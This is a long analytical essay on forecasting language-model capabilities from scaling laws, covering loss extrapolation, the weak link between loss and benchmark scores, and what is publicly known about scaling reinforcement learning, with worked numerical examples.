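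The standard formula may also be too simple. Zhao and Ren (2026) argue in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* that a sum of several power laws describes loss better. Some of these terms matter in small models but become negligible in large ones, so the best-fitting exponent changes with scale. Fitting several terms to a narrow range of small models is unreliable, because different combinations produce nearly identical curves within that range and noise determines which one fits best. They propose a fitting method that is less sensitive to this noise.

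The method had an average error of 5.89% on held-out results from Pythia, a public family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 10.22% on versions trained on deduplicated text. The abstract doesn't specify whether these are percentages of the total loss or of the part above the floor. For a model like Chinchilla, a 5.89% error would be 0.11 if measured against the total, which is more than the gap between the two fits at 2 trillion parameters, but only about 0.015 if measured against the part above the floor.

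The test on DeepMind's runs is easier to interpret. An initial fit to small pilot runs gave a model-size exponent of 0.67, and the method's corrections lowered it to 0.56 and then 0.53. At high compute, the corrections removed up to 76% of the penalty from choosing the wrong model size. But Zhao and Ren designed their method years after DeepMind published these results, so the test is weaker evidence than a forecast would be.

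Other public tests have extrapolated further. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, predicted the loss of models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters from experiments that used about 300 times less compute. Porian and colleagues extended their tuned curve by a factor of only three, to a 901-million-parameter model, whose loss of 2.943 fell within the predicted trend. The same type of curve extrapolated poorly when fitted to their untuned experiments. Good predictions in open research thus seem to depend on training models consistently well at every size, which is expensive.

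### A public forecast made in advance

In all of these tests, researchers could see the result before deciding what to publish. Researchers who register a forecast before the run give up that option. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes one such forecast. Before starting a run of 10^23 FLOP in spring 2026, Marin, a project that develops language models in public, announced that it expected a loss of 2.252. The model was a mixture of experts, so it used only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token.

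The finished model beat the forecast, but this shows little about the forecast's accuracy, because a loss of either 2.25 or 2.15 would have beaten it. Calculating the error requires the final loss, and calculating the extrapolation ratio requires the compute of the largest run in the fit. With those two numbers, Marin's result would be directly comparable with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which had a ratio of about 10,000. The open project's advantage is that anyone could see the prediction during the run, so Marin could not have hidden a failure.

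Marin's forecast also gives a rough idea of how far off a prediction can be when its constants were fitted to another project's models. By the 6ND rule, training a model with 16 billion active parameters on 10^23 FLOP would use about a trillion tokens. Both sets of Chinchilla constants then give a loss of about 2.0, which is roughly 0.2 to 0.25 below Marin's own forecast. The gap doesn't mean that Marin's methods were worse than DeepMind's in 2022, because the two projects used different text and probably different tokenizers, and the Chinchilla formula was never meant for mixtures of experts. Those differences shifted the expected loss by more than the published Chinchilla constants predict it would fall with 816 times as much compute.

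Runs of this size also narrow the compute gap between public research and the frontier. The hypothetical 2-trillion-parameter model would use 160,000 times the compute of DeepMind's largest fixed budget, but only 4,800 times that of Marin's run. OpenAI has already predicted loss successfully across a gap larger than 4,800-fold. The size of the gap alone is therefore becoming a weaker objection to public forecasts, at least for researchers who can include a run like Marin's in their fit.

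### Do small models pick the right winner?

A developer choosing between two methods needs to know only which will be better at full size, not the exact loss of either. Errors that affect both predictions equally cancel out in the comparison.

Lourie and colleagues tried this on the question of where to put the normalisation layers in each block of a transformer, the standard design for language models. These layers keep the model's internal numbers in a stable range, and the field took years to settle where they should go. The original design put them after each block's main operation, but most developers now put them before it. Using models with 4 million and 34 million parameters, and a check at 134 million, the team found that the modern arrangement was easier to tune and had lower loss across the sizes tested.

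Beyond those sizes, the answer depended on whether the two designs were assumed to share an irreducible loss. If they did, the modern design stayed ahead, but if each had its own, the fitted curves crossed and the older design eventually won. Both versions predicted the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so the data didn't show which assumption was right. Lourie and colleagues preferred the modern design because it was better where the curves were most reliable, and because a design that is hard to tune is worse in practice. That is a sensible engineering judgement, but it draws on several kinds of evidence, and an outsider couldn't have reached it from the fitted law alone.

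Zhao and Ren report that their method, using models with 1 million parameters, chose the best available data mixture for models with 1 billion. They tested it on RegMix, a public benchmark that varies the proportions of 17 types of text. Models about a thousand times smaller than the target can evidently be useful for choosing its training data. However, the test covered only one set of mixtures, and the target was still tiny by frontier standards.

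Poor tuning can also produce a false ranking. Porian and colleagues found that better hyperparameters and a shorter warmup each lowered the loss of small models by up to 0.5 but made little difference to larger ones, while the benefit of learning-rate decay grew with compute. A lab that compared these changes only at its smallest scale would have ranked them in the wrong order for a large run. Rankings are therefore most trustworthy when the lead is stable or growing across several well-tuned model sizes, which an outsider who sees only one small comparison cannot check.

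### What outsiders would need from the developer

An outsider trying to forecast a frontier model's loss lacks four things that its developer has.

The data mixture affects the constants and exponents. DeepSeek attributed its model-size exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 to the quality of that dataset. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same text and suspect that DeepSeek had trained on some of it more than once. Since two open papers can differ this much on the same public dataset, a fit to public text is a weak basis for predicting the results of a private mixture.

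Researchers still dispute how architecture affects scaling laws. Li and colleagues cite one study in which better architectures changed only the irreducible loss, and another suggesting that the effect is larger. An outsider could keep the public exponents and replace only the irreducible loss if the first study is right, but would need to replace the exponents too if the second is.

The optimizer and its settings are the third unknown. Even careful public formulas disagree about the settings. For the same models, DeepSeek and Porian et al. recommend learning rates that differ by a factor of two to three.

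The most basic problem is that loss depends on the held-out set. The two Chinchilla fits never predict a loss below 1.69 and 1.82 on DeepMind's text, so no amount of compute would bring their predictions down to the 0.76 that OpenAI reported for one model on its internal code. An outsider cannot adjust the formula without testing some models of known size on that code.

*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* finds that a simple curve relates the losses of models trained on two different datasets when the models are paired by training compute. The curve held for models with 20 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it. An outsider could in principle use such a curve to convert a public scaling law into one for a developer's data, but would need to know the training compute of the developer's models, which OpenAI left off its chart.

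Defenders of scaling laws can reply that developers have all four of these things and that their forecasts work. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models trained with the same methods and measured on the same code. Li and colleagues also list the scaling laws for Llama 3 and DeepSeek's first language model as validated by their teams. The defenders are right about the method, since none of the failures described above suggests that extrapolating loss is hopeless, and most of them shrink or disappear when one team controls the data, architecture, tuning and test.

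Published successes in predicting loss don't help an outsider much, because they depend on conditions that outsiders cannot reproduce. They are also a selected sample. A frontier developer can probably forecast its own loss well while its methods stay fixed, but anyone using public constants probably can't match that accuracy.

Outsiders could predict a frontier model's loss if its developer disclosed a few results from smaller models. The formula OpenAI used for GPT-4, L = aC^b + c, has three unknown constants, so the loss and relative compute of three models trained with the same methods would be enough to determine them, and a fourth model would test the fit. OpenAI's 13 published losses wouldn't work, even with compute figures, because its methods changed between models. The small models it trained to plan a single large run would be far more useful, and there are probably dozens of them.

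## Does a model's loss predict what it can do?

Loss predicts fairly well how strong a base model is compared with others trained on similar text, but it predicts poorly whether a finished model can do a particular task. Researchers found a regular link between loss and score on only 18 of the 46 benchmark tasks they checked. Two OpenAI models released almost three years apart have nearly the same loss but very different abilities.

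### Two predictions in a row

A researcher who wants to forecast a benchmark score from compute usually makes two predictions. A scaling law turns the planned compute into an expected loss. Another curve, fitted to models that already have both a loss and a score, then turns that loss into a score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form of the loss-to-score curve:

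score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

Researchers fit a, b and c separately for each task. Predicting loss first is useful because several teams have found that two models with the same loss tend to get the same score, even when one is larger and the other was trained on more text.

Any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. On OpenAI's internal code, loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. For a hypothetical frontier run, the two sets of Chinchilla constants give losses that differ by 0.084, more than half of that drop. The two figures come from different text, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a seemingly small error in loss could correspond to a large difference in ability.

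Even a perfect forecast of loss would not fix the problems with the loss-to-score curve. The curve's shape depends on how the benchmark awards points, which wrong answers it offers, what text the developer used to train the model and measure its loss, and what further training the base model received.

### Steady progress and sudden success

Suppose a task takes many steps, like a long proof, and a single mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes an n-step task with probability p^n. Now suppose each new generation of models makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

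| Generation | Mistakes per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 78% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 88% | 53% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.625% | 94% | 73% | 29% |

On a benchmark of a hundred 200-step tasks, the first two generations would almost certainly score zero, and the third would probably score zero or one. The fourth would solve about 8 tasks and the fifth about 29. The underlying improvement was the same every time, but someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the models had suddenly gained a new ability.

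The negative logarithm of the success rate, which OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's coding scores, shows the steady improvement again. For the 200-step task it is 21.1, 10.3, 5.1, 2.5 and 1.3, roughly halving with each generation. Measuring these values would take a great many attempts, though, because the second generation in the table succeeds only about once in 28,500 attempts.

On real tasks, models can correct their own mistakes, which makes it even harder to forecast performance from loss. If later training taught the fourth-generation model to correct half of its mistakes, its success rate on the 200-step task would rise from 8% to 29%, the same as the fifth generation's, but its pretraining loss would not change.

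As Lourie and colleagues note, changing the metric sometimes turns an apparent breakthrough into a smooth trend, but other researchers have found breakthroughs that persist whichever metric they use.

### Right answers compete with wrong ones

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, which creates a different problem. Evaluators usually take a base model's answer to be the option it assigns the highest probability, so the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

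A model's loss on the right answer to a question can fall steadily while its score drops and then recovers. In a hypothetical question with four options, a model scores one point if it gives the right answer a higher probability than any other option. A small model gives the right answer 6% and the wrong ones 4%, 3% and 2%, with the rest going to text that isn't an option, so it scores one. A larger model has learned more about the subject and gives the right answer 30%, but it has also learned a common misconception and gives one wrong answer 35%, so it scores zero. A still larger model gives the right answer 60% and the misconception 25%, so it scores one again. Across the three models, the loss on the right answer falls from 2.81 to 1.20 to 0.51.

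In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this effect across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Evaluators start with the log-probability of the right answer and convert it, in several steps, into a right-or-wrong mark. The team found that these steps progressively weaken the relationship with scale. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how probability moves among particular wrong answers, and a general measure such as average loss contains little information about that.

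Meta's forecast for its largest Llama 3 model shows that the two-step method can still work. Meta first used small models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP to predict the large model's average negative log-probability on the right answers to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It then converted that figure into accuracy with a curve fitted to the same small models and the older Llama 2 family. The forecast was only slightly below the model's actual score.

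Meta's task was easier because it predicted loss on the benchmark's own answers, which is much more closely related to the score than loss on general text is, and because it had larger models for the loss-to-score curve. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Meta therefore had to extend that curve to only about 45 times as much compute, compared with 3,800 times for the compute-to-loss curve. An outsider could build a similar loss-to-score curve from public models, but would still lack the developer's small runs. Meta's result is also only one success, on a fairly easy benchmark that Meta chose.

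### How often the link holds

To find out how typical such successes are, Lourie and colleagues plotted score against loss for 46 tasks that Gadre's team had used in its work on scaling, then sorted the plots by shape. On 18 tasks, or 39%, the scores followed the expected curve closely. The other 28 were irregular. On some, scores got worse as loss fell, or improved at first and then got worse. On others, scores were too noisy to be useful, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

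They also found that the choice of held-out text could change which training data looked better. When the team measured loss on C4, a web dataset, models trained on C4 scored the same at a given loss as models trained on RedPajama, another web dataset, on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. When it measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from loss on C4 to loss on code changed which dataset looked better, from RedPajama to C4.

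This is a reason for caution when inferring a model's abilities from OpenAI's chart, which also measures loss on code. OpenAI has surely changed its training data several times since 2022, so the same loss may correspond to different abilities in 2023 and 2026.

Small differences in testing also mattered. Ian Magnusson and colleagues had trained models on some of the same datasets as Gadre's team and tested them on ten of the same tasks. Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4 for models from both projects, including 200 checkpoints from Magnusson's with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. They show three tasks on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose cleanly in Magnusson's results but went up and down in Gadre's, where the test offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend because their losses were too close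 together, but a trend began to appear in Gadre's, which covered a wider range of losses.

The 39% figure comes from small models, and some of the tasks were probably too hard for any of them, which would produce a flat or noisy plot, so it should not be treated as the success rate of frontier forecasts. BoolQ shows that a wider range of losses can reveal a trend. But someone trying to forecast a worrying new capability has the same problem, because the models available for the fit can't do the task yet. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers must check for a predictable trend on each task and in their own setting before relying on one, but nobody can run that check on an ability that has not appeared.

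Averages across tasks are more predictable than results on single tasks because some of the irregularities cancel out. Gadre's team used experiments with 20 times less compute to predict the average error of its two large models across a set of tasks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about 30 public models from different organisations and found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the models got better at compressing text. That is some of the best public support for treating loss as a measure of general ability, but a forecast that average ability will rise gives little warning of any particular skill.

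### Forecasting from models that are already public

Researchers can also look for patterns in the scores of released models without using loss. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this with around 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* and found that a few underlying numbers account for most of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks. Within a family of models, such as Llama 2, these numbers rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

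The team then used weaker models to fit a curve relating the underlying numbers to performance on a harder task, and predicted from it how stronger models would do. Several abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, though they had seemed to appear suddenly. The method also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks) from its scores on simpler tests.

This is impressive and needs no help from the developer, but GPT-4 already existed and had scores on the simpler tests. To forecast a model before its release, an outsider would need to know its training compute and how efficient its model family is, and OpenAI publishes neither.

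Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask the more modest question of how high a model's score can go after later training, given the compute used for its base model. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and more than 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that should have 98% of models below it at any given level of compute. Fitting the top of the range keeps the many badly trained models from lowering the estimate, and leaving out the highest 2% limits the influence of outliers.

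At 10^24 FLOP, about a thirty-eighth of the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model, the estimated attainable scores were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 83% | mostly, with some drift |
| BBH | varied reasoning problems | 70% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | broad academic knowledge | 56% | yes |
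| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 54% | no, later models did better |
| MUSR | reasoning over long stories | 54% | yes |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | yes |

Zhang and colleagues tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Two points is a large margin here, because only 2% of models should be above the curve, and an error of that size could mean that twice as many were. The measure also doesn't show how far above the curve those models were.

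Averaged over the benchmarks, the curves had a calibration error of 2.2% on later models, against 3.6% for a flat line that ignored compute, a smaller improvement than one might expect. The later periods lasted only three months each, and the team avoided extrapolating by comparing models only where the earlier and later periods overlapped in compute. The results therefore support using these curves to estimate what an open model of familiar size should achieve next quarter, but the team did not test predictions for a model with ten times more compute than any before it.

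Zhang and colleagues used public leaderboards to check closed frontier models for contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into the training data. They found no clear evidence that it had inflated scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. This is useful reassurance that the frontier scores are real, but it doesn't help forecast future scores.

Their comparison of base and post-trained models bears more directly on loss. Base models already scored close to the attainable limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Pretraining therefore seems to supply most of what a knowledge test requires, while a forecast of mathematical ability from the base model alone would be much too low. Mathematics is also the benchmark on which the limit kept rising at fixed compute, so an old loss-to-score curve would become outdated fastest there.

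### Models with the same loss

The losses that OpenAI released let outsiders compare frontier models from different years that have the same loss, which they could not do with public research. On Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have the same loss, as do GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. If that reading is right, loss alone does not determine what a finished model can do, because GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4. Mowshowitz attributes the difference mostly to later training.

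Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index help date the change. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, 128.8. Their ranges largely overlap, from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o. Up to May 2024, then, loss stayed nearly flat while the index rose slowly.

After that, the two measures stopped moving together. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out that the best score on the index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that the change came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in that period. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that its loss started to fall about seven times as fast in 2026, yet by nostalgebraist's reading, its index scores have risen in a roughly straight line since the 2024 speedup.

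This counts against using loss to forecast benchmark scores a year or so ahead, at least at a company that is also changing its later training. It counts less against the idea that loss matters at all. The index data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, and some of OpenAI's lowest-loss models were too recent or too restricted to have affected the trend much. A set of benchmarks may also not measure abilities that lower loss brings, such as solving open problems in mathematics.

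A similar but less certain comparison is possible for Anthropic, which released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. Epoch AI scores the first at 130.0 and lists the second as a new record among models without extended reasoning, which implies a score above the previous record of 132.7, held by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the two Claude models share a base model, as their common name suggests, later training added more than 2.7 points in four months, at least as much as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

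In the discussion on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026), a commenter infers from Kaplan's charts that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 also came from one pretraining run. Lifland notes that an internal Anthropic model scores 186.3 on the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. These scores are not comparable with Epoch's. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the index, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and has only a sparse statistical link to the public one.

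Anthropic's index scores began rising faster in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's did, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes. Anthropic's loss curve could also help test this explanation. If the loss fell no faster than usual at that time, that would support it, while a sharp drop would point towards pretraining.

### Does lower loss bring new abilities?

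Pachocki thinks later training mostly brings out ability that the base model already has, so he would not accept GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as evidence that loss fails to predict what a model can do. He says in OpenAI's post that GPT-4's base model was already good enough to make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, and that OpenAI later drew on that ability to create its reasoning models. If he is right, the two models could have similar latent ability, with OpenAI making much better use of it in GPT-5.2.

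OpenAI could do much to settle this by giving GPT-4's base model the same later training as GPT-5.2's. If the result came close to GPT-5.2, then loss was a good measure of potential, and the three years of progress came from learning to exploit that potential. If it fell well short, the newer base model must have some advantage that loss on code did not measure, perhaps because its training text contained more worked mathematics. Only OpenAI can run this experiment, and it hasn't said whether it has.

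Pachocki's evidence for a link between loss and ability is that new abilities appeared as loss fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 had a lower loss and could reason step by step, and models with a loss below 0.8 showed what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The mathematical case is the most persuasive because OpenAI had also been giving open problems to earlier models, and the breakthroughs began only with the model whose loss was 0.76.

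He acknowledges, however, that he made these matches after the fact, writing that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer long known for his warnings about AI, put it more bluntly in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki's account of his own experience supports the view that a measure can track general progress well and still be useless for predicting what comes next.

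Mowshowitz also objects that lower loss and better mathematics went together while everything else at OpenAI was improving, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other. The new mathematics model presumably had better reinforcement learning as well as a better base model. A few cases where loss matched ability cannot separate these causes, because the models with lower loss were mostly also newer. Release date would have predicted the models' abilities about as well.

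The useful cases are models whose loss did not fit their date. GPT-4.5 had an unusually low loss for early 2025, but it did much worse at contest mathematics than the small reasoning model o3-mini. GPT-5.2 had a high loss for late 2025 but was still far ahead of GPT-4. In both cases, later training predicted the finished model's ability better than loss did. The most plausible explanation seems to be that the open problems required both a strong base model and modern reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.5 had only the former. That would explain why Pachocki, who sees the later techniques applied to one base model after another, attaches so much importance to the base.

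Lower loss could also plausibly bring new abilities, because although most tokens in a text are easy to predict, a few require working something out, such as the result of a calculation or the next step in a proof. Suppose that one token in a thousand is of this kind, and that a model's typical probability for such tokens rises from 1% to 50%. This would be a huge gain in ability, yet average loss would fall by only 0.004, too little to notice on OpenAI's chart. Learning the house style of the code it is tested on could lower a model's loss by ten times as much. Average loss does not distinguish between these two kinds of improvement, so reporting loss on the hard tokens separately would be more informative.

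Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, defends the weaker claim that models with lower loss are better, and that better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. Mowshowitz agrees, and little in the public research contradicts it if later training stays the same. Kaplan similarly calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But a regulator or safety team usually needs to know whether a model will be able to do something specific, such as break into a well-defended network, and they can't work that out from either statement.

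Pachocki's forecast of further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 has the same limitation. He writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today, so almost any impressive result from a model in that range would appear to confirm the forecast. OpenAI could make it testable by publishing three things before it trains such a model: a list of tasks that its current models fail, the success rate it expects on each, and a second set of predictions based only on the date.

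## What is publicly known about how reinforcement learning scales?

Public research shows that performance can follow a predictable S-shaped curve as reinforcement learning compute grows, at least for fairly small models learning mathematics with automatic grading. The main public tests only doubled or tripled the compute, and they began after most of the improvement had happened. Closed developers have published smoothly rising curves without absolute compute figures, so outsiders can't tell how far their models were from a ceiling.

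### What the curve measures

Pretraining teaches a model to predict each token of a text, and loss directly measures how well it does this. Reinforcement learning instead rewards whole attempts at a problem, and a correct solution gets full reward even if no human would have worded it that way. A model can therefore get much better at solving problems while its predictions of human text stay the same or get worse.

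Researchers instead plot the success rate on a set of tasks against the compute used for reinforcement learning. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@16 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the curve must eventually flatten, possibly well below that limit.

### The S-shaped law

The most thorough public study comes from a team at Meta and several universities. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They then fitted

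R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the success rate after C GPU-hours and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets the steepness. With four times the midpoint's compute, a model has made 80% of its gain if B is 1, and 91% if B is 1.7.

In the main test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The later results closely matched the prediction. In a second test, on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout model, the team fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted results up to 45,000 with similar accuracy.

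These tests are less demanding than they sound. On the published constants, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. For Scout, the figures are 90% and 98%. In either case, a prediction of no further improvement would have been off by less than a tenth of the total gain. The results show that training remained stable and levelled off where the fit predicted, which many earlier methods failed to do. They provide little evidence that anyone can estimate the ceiling before the curve starts to flatten.

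Khatri and colleagues also extrapolated by factors of only 2 and 2.8, compared with about 10,000 for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. They predicted the later part of a run from its earlier part, whereas OpenAI used small models to predict a large one. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work scaling laws that cover model size and pretraining compute.

### Reading off a ceiling

The published constants for the 100,000-hour run are A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. If the model started with a success rate of 35%, the formula gives 51.4% at 12,500 GPU-hours, 58.7% at 25,000 and 62.4% at 50,000. A researcher might have only these three results and want to recover the ceiling.

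The gains over the starting rate are 0.1645, 0.2371 and 0.2744, and their reciprocals are 6.08, 4.22 and 3.64. The reciprocal falls by 1.86 in the first doubling of compute and by 0.57 in the second, which is smaller by a factor of about 3.25. Under the formula, the fall shrinks by the same factor with every further doubling, so the remaining falls add up to 0.57 / (3.25 − 1), or about 0.25. The reciprocal therefore settles at 3.39, which means a gain of 0.295 and a ceiling of 64.5%.

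The calculation recovers the right ceiling because the points were generated from the formula. The table shows how the estimate changes if the last of the three results is wrong by one percentage point.

| Results used, in GPU-hours | Success rates | Ceiling if the last result is 1 point too low | Ceiling if it is 1 point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,563, 3,125 and 6,250 | 36.0%, 38.1%, 43.2% | 50% | above 100% |
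| 3,125, 6,250 and 12,500 | 38.1%, 43.2%, 51.4% | 59% | 73% |
| 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 | 51.4%, 58.7%, 62.4% | 62% | 67% |

Before the midpoint, a one-point error makes the ceiling almost impossible to estimate. Real fits reduce the effect of noise by using dozens of results, but they also assume that the formula is right. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times, close to where the run levelled off. Three repeated runs with a smaller batch gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of each other. However, the S-curve fits only considered ceilings between 45% and 80%, so they could not have returned the power law's 100%.

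The choice of formula matters just as much in newer work. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-curve and a log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both formulas matched the data almost perfectly. The team then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

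A straight line can closely fit the middle of an S-curve. In the example above, the success rate rises by 8.2 points between 6,250 and 12,500 GPU-hours. If it kept rising by 8.2 points per doubling, it would reach 76% at 100,000 GPU-hours, but the S-curve gives 64%.

### Which choices raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found several changes that trade training speed against the performance ceiling, and others that mainly affect speed. A developer that could afford a long run would accept slower training for a higher ceiling.

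| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model) | 61% to 71% | matched the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the compute |
| Longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 61% to 64.5% | slower at first |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 512) | 60.5% to 64.5% | slower at first |
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | 52% to 61% in an early recipe, little change in the final one | varied with the recipe |
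| Generating attempts continuously instead of in alternating phases | slight rise | much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the rewards | little change | little change |

Short experiments can lead researchers to pick the wrong method. With the fitted constants and the same assumed starting rate of 35%, the model with shorter attempts leads by about six points at 16,000 GPU-hours. The model with longer attempts catches up at around 32,000 GPU-hours and leads from then on.

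The precision result suggests that a ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. Rounding errors had made the software that generated attempts disagree slightly with the software that learned from them. Fixing this raised the ceiling by nine points in the early recipe, but made little difference for a model of the same size once the team had made its other improvements. An outsider who measures a low ceiling with an open recipe might therefore be measuring a flaw that a frontier developer has already fixed.

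### What closed developers have shown

OpenAI published the first widely discussed scaling curves for reinforcement learning in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1. One plot shows the model's AIME score rising with the compute used in training, and the other with the compute used to answer each problem. Both compute axes are logarithmic, but neither gives amounts, and the post doesn't give the model's size or describe its training tasks. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that a log axis can make progress look better than it is, because equal steps along it represent ever larger increases in compute.

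A later OpenAI plot shows that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, but the presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers that the axis showed reinforcement-learning compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the plot already scored around 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model trained with so little compute in total could hardly have scored that high.

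OpenAI (2025) wrote in its announcement of o3 that it had increased both training compute and thinking by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* quotes an OpenAI researcher who credited o3's advantage over o1 to more reinforcement learning. He was well placed to know, but outsiders can't separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from the effect of longer thinking.

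xAI said at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase from Grok 3 as similar to the one from o1 to o3, so roughly tenfold. That is a larger claim than OpenAI made for o3, because it compares the stage with pretraining. But without a figure for Grok's pretraining compute, it still doesn't give an absolute amount.

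The clearest disclosure from 2026 is Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Its plots show pass@1 and pass@16 rising log-linearly on the training tasks, and accuracy rising smoothly on tasks not seen in training. The horizontal axis counts training steps instead of compute, and the compute per step can vary greatly. Meta says that on some evaluations the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to use far fewer tokens, and then began writing longer solutions again. If its training attempts changed length in the same way, the same number of steps used quite different amounts of compute at different stages of training.

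All of these curves are still rising. As the worked example shows, their ceilings could be distant or only a few doublings away.

### How much compute this stage uses

Developers of open-weight models have disclosed more. The figures below are for models released in 2025, and two of them disagree.

| Model | Reinforcement-learning compute | Share of pretraining compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
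| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800 GPU-hours | 3.75% | DeepSeek's figures, in Khatri and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 20% | an outside estimate, in Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, about 10^23 FLOP | under 1% | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's figures |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 FLOP | under 0.01% | Epoch AI, from Microsoft's report |

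The 20% estimate for R1 looks high, even though R1-Zero and R1 are different models built on the same base and their shares need not match. If the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, as Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's model, R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours would supply only about 10^23 FLOP. R1 would have needed about six times as much computing as R1-Zero to reach the estimate.

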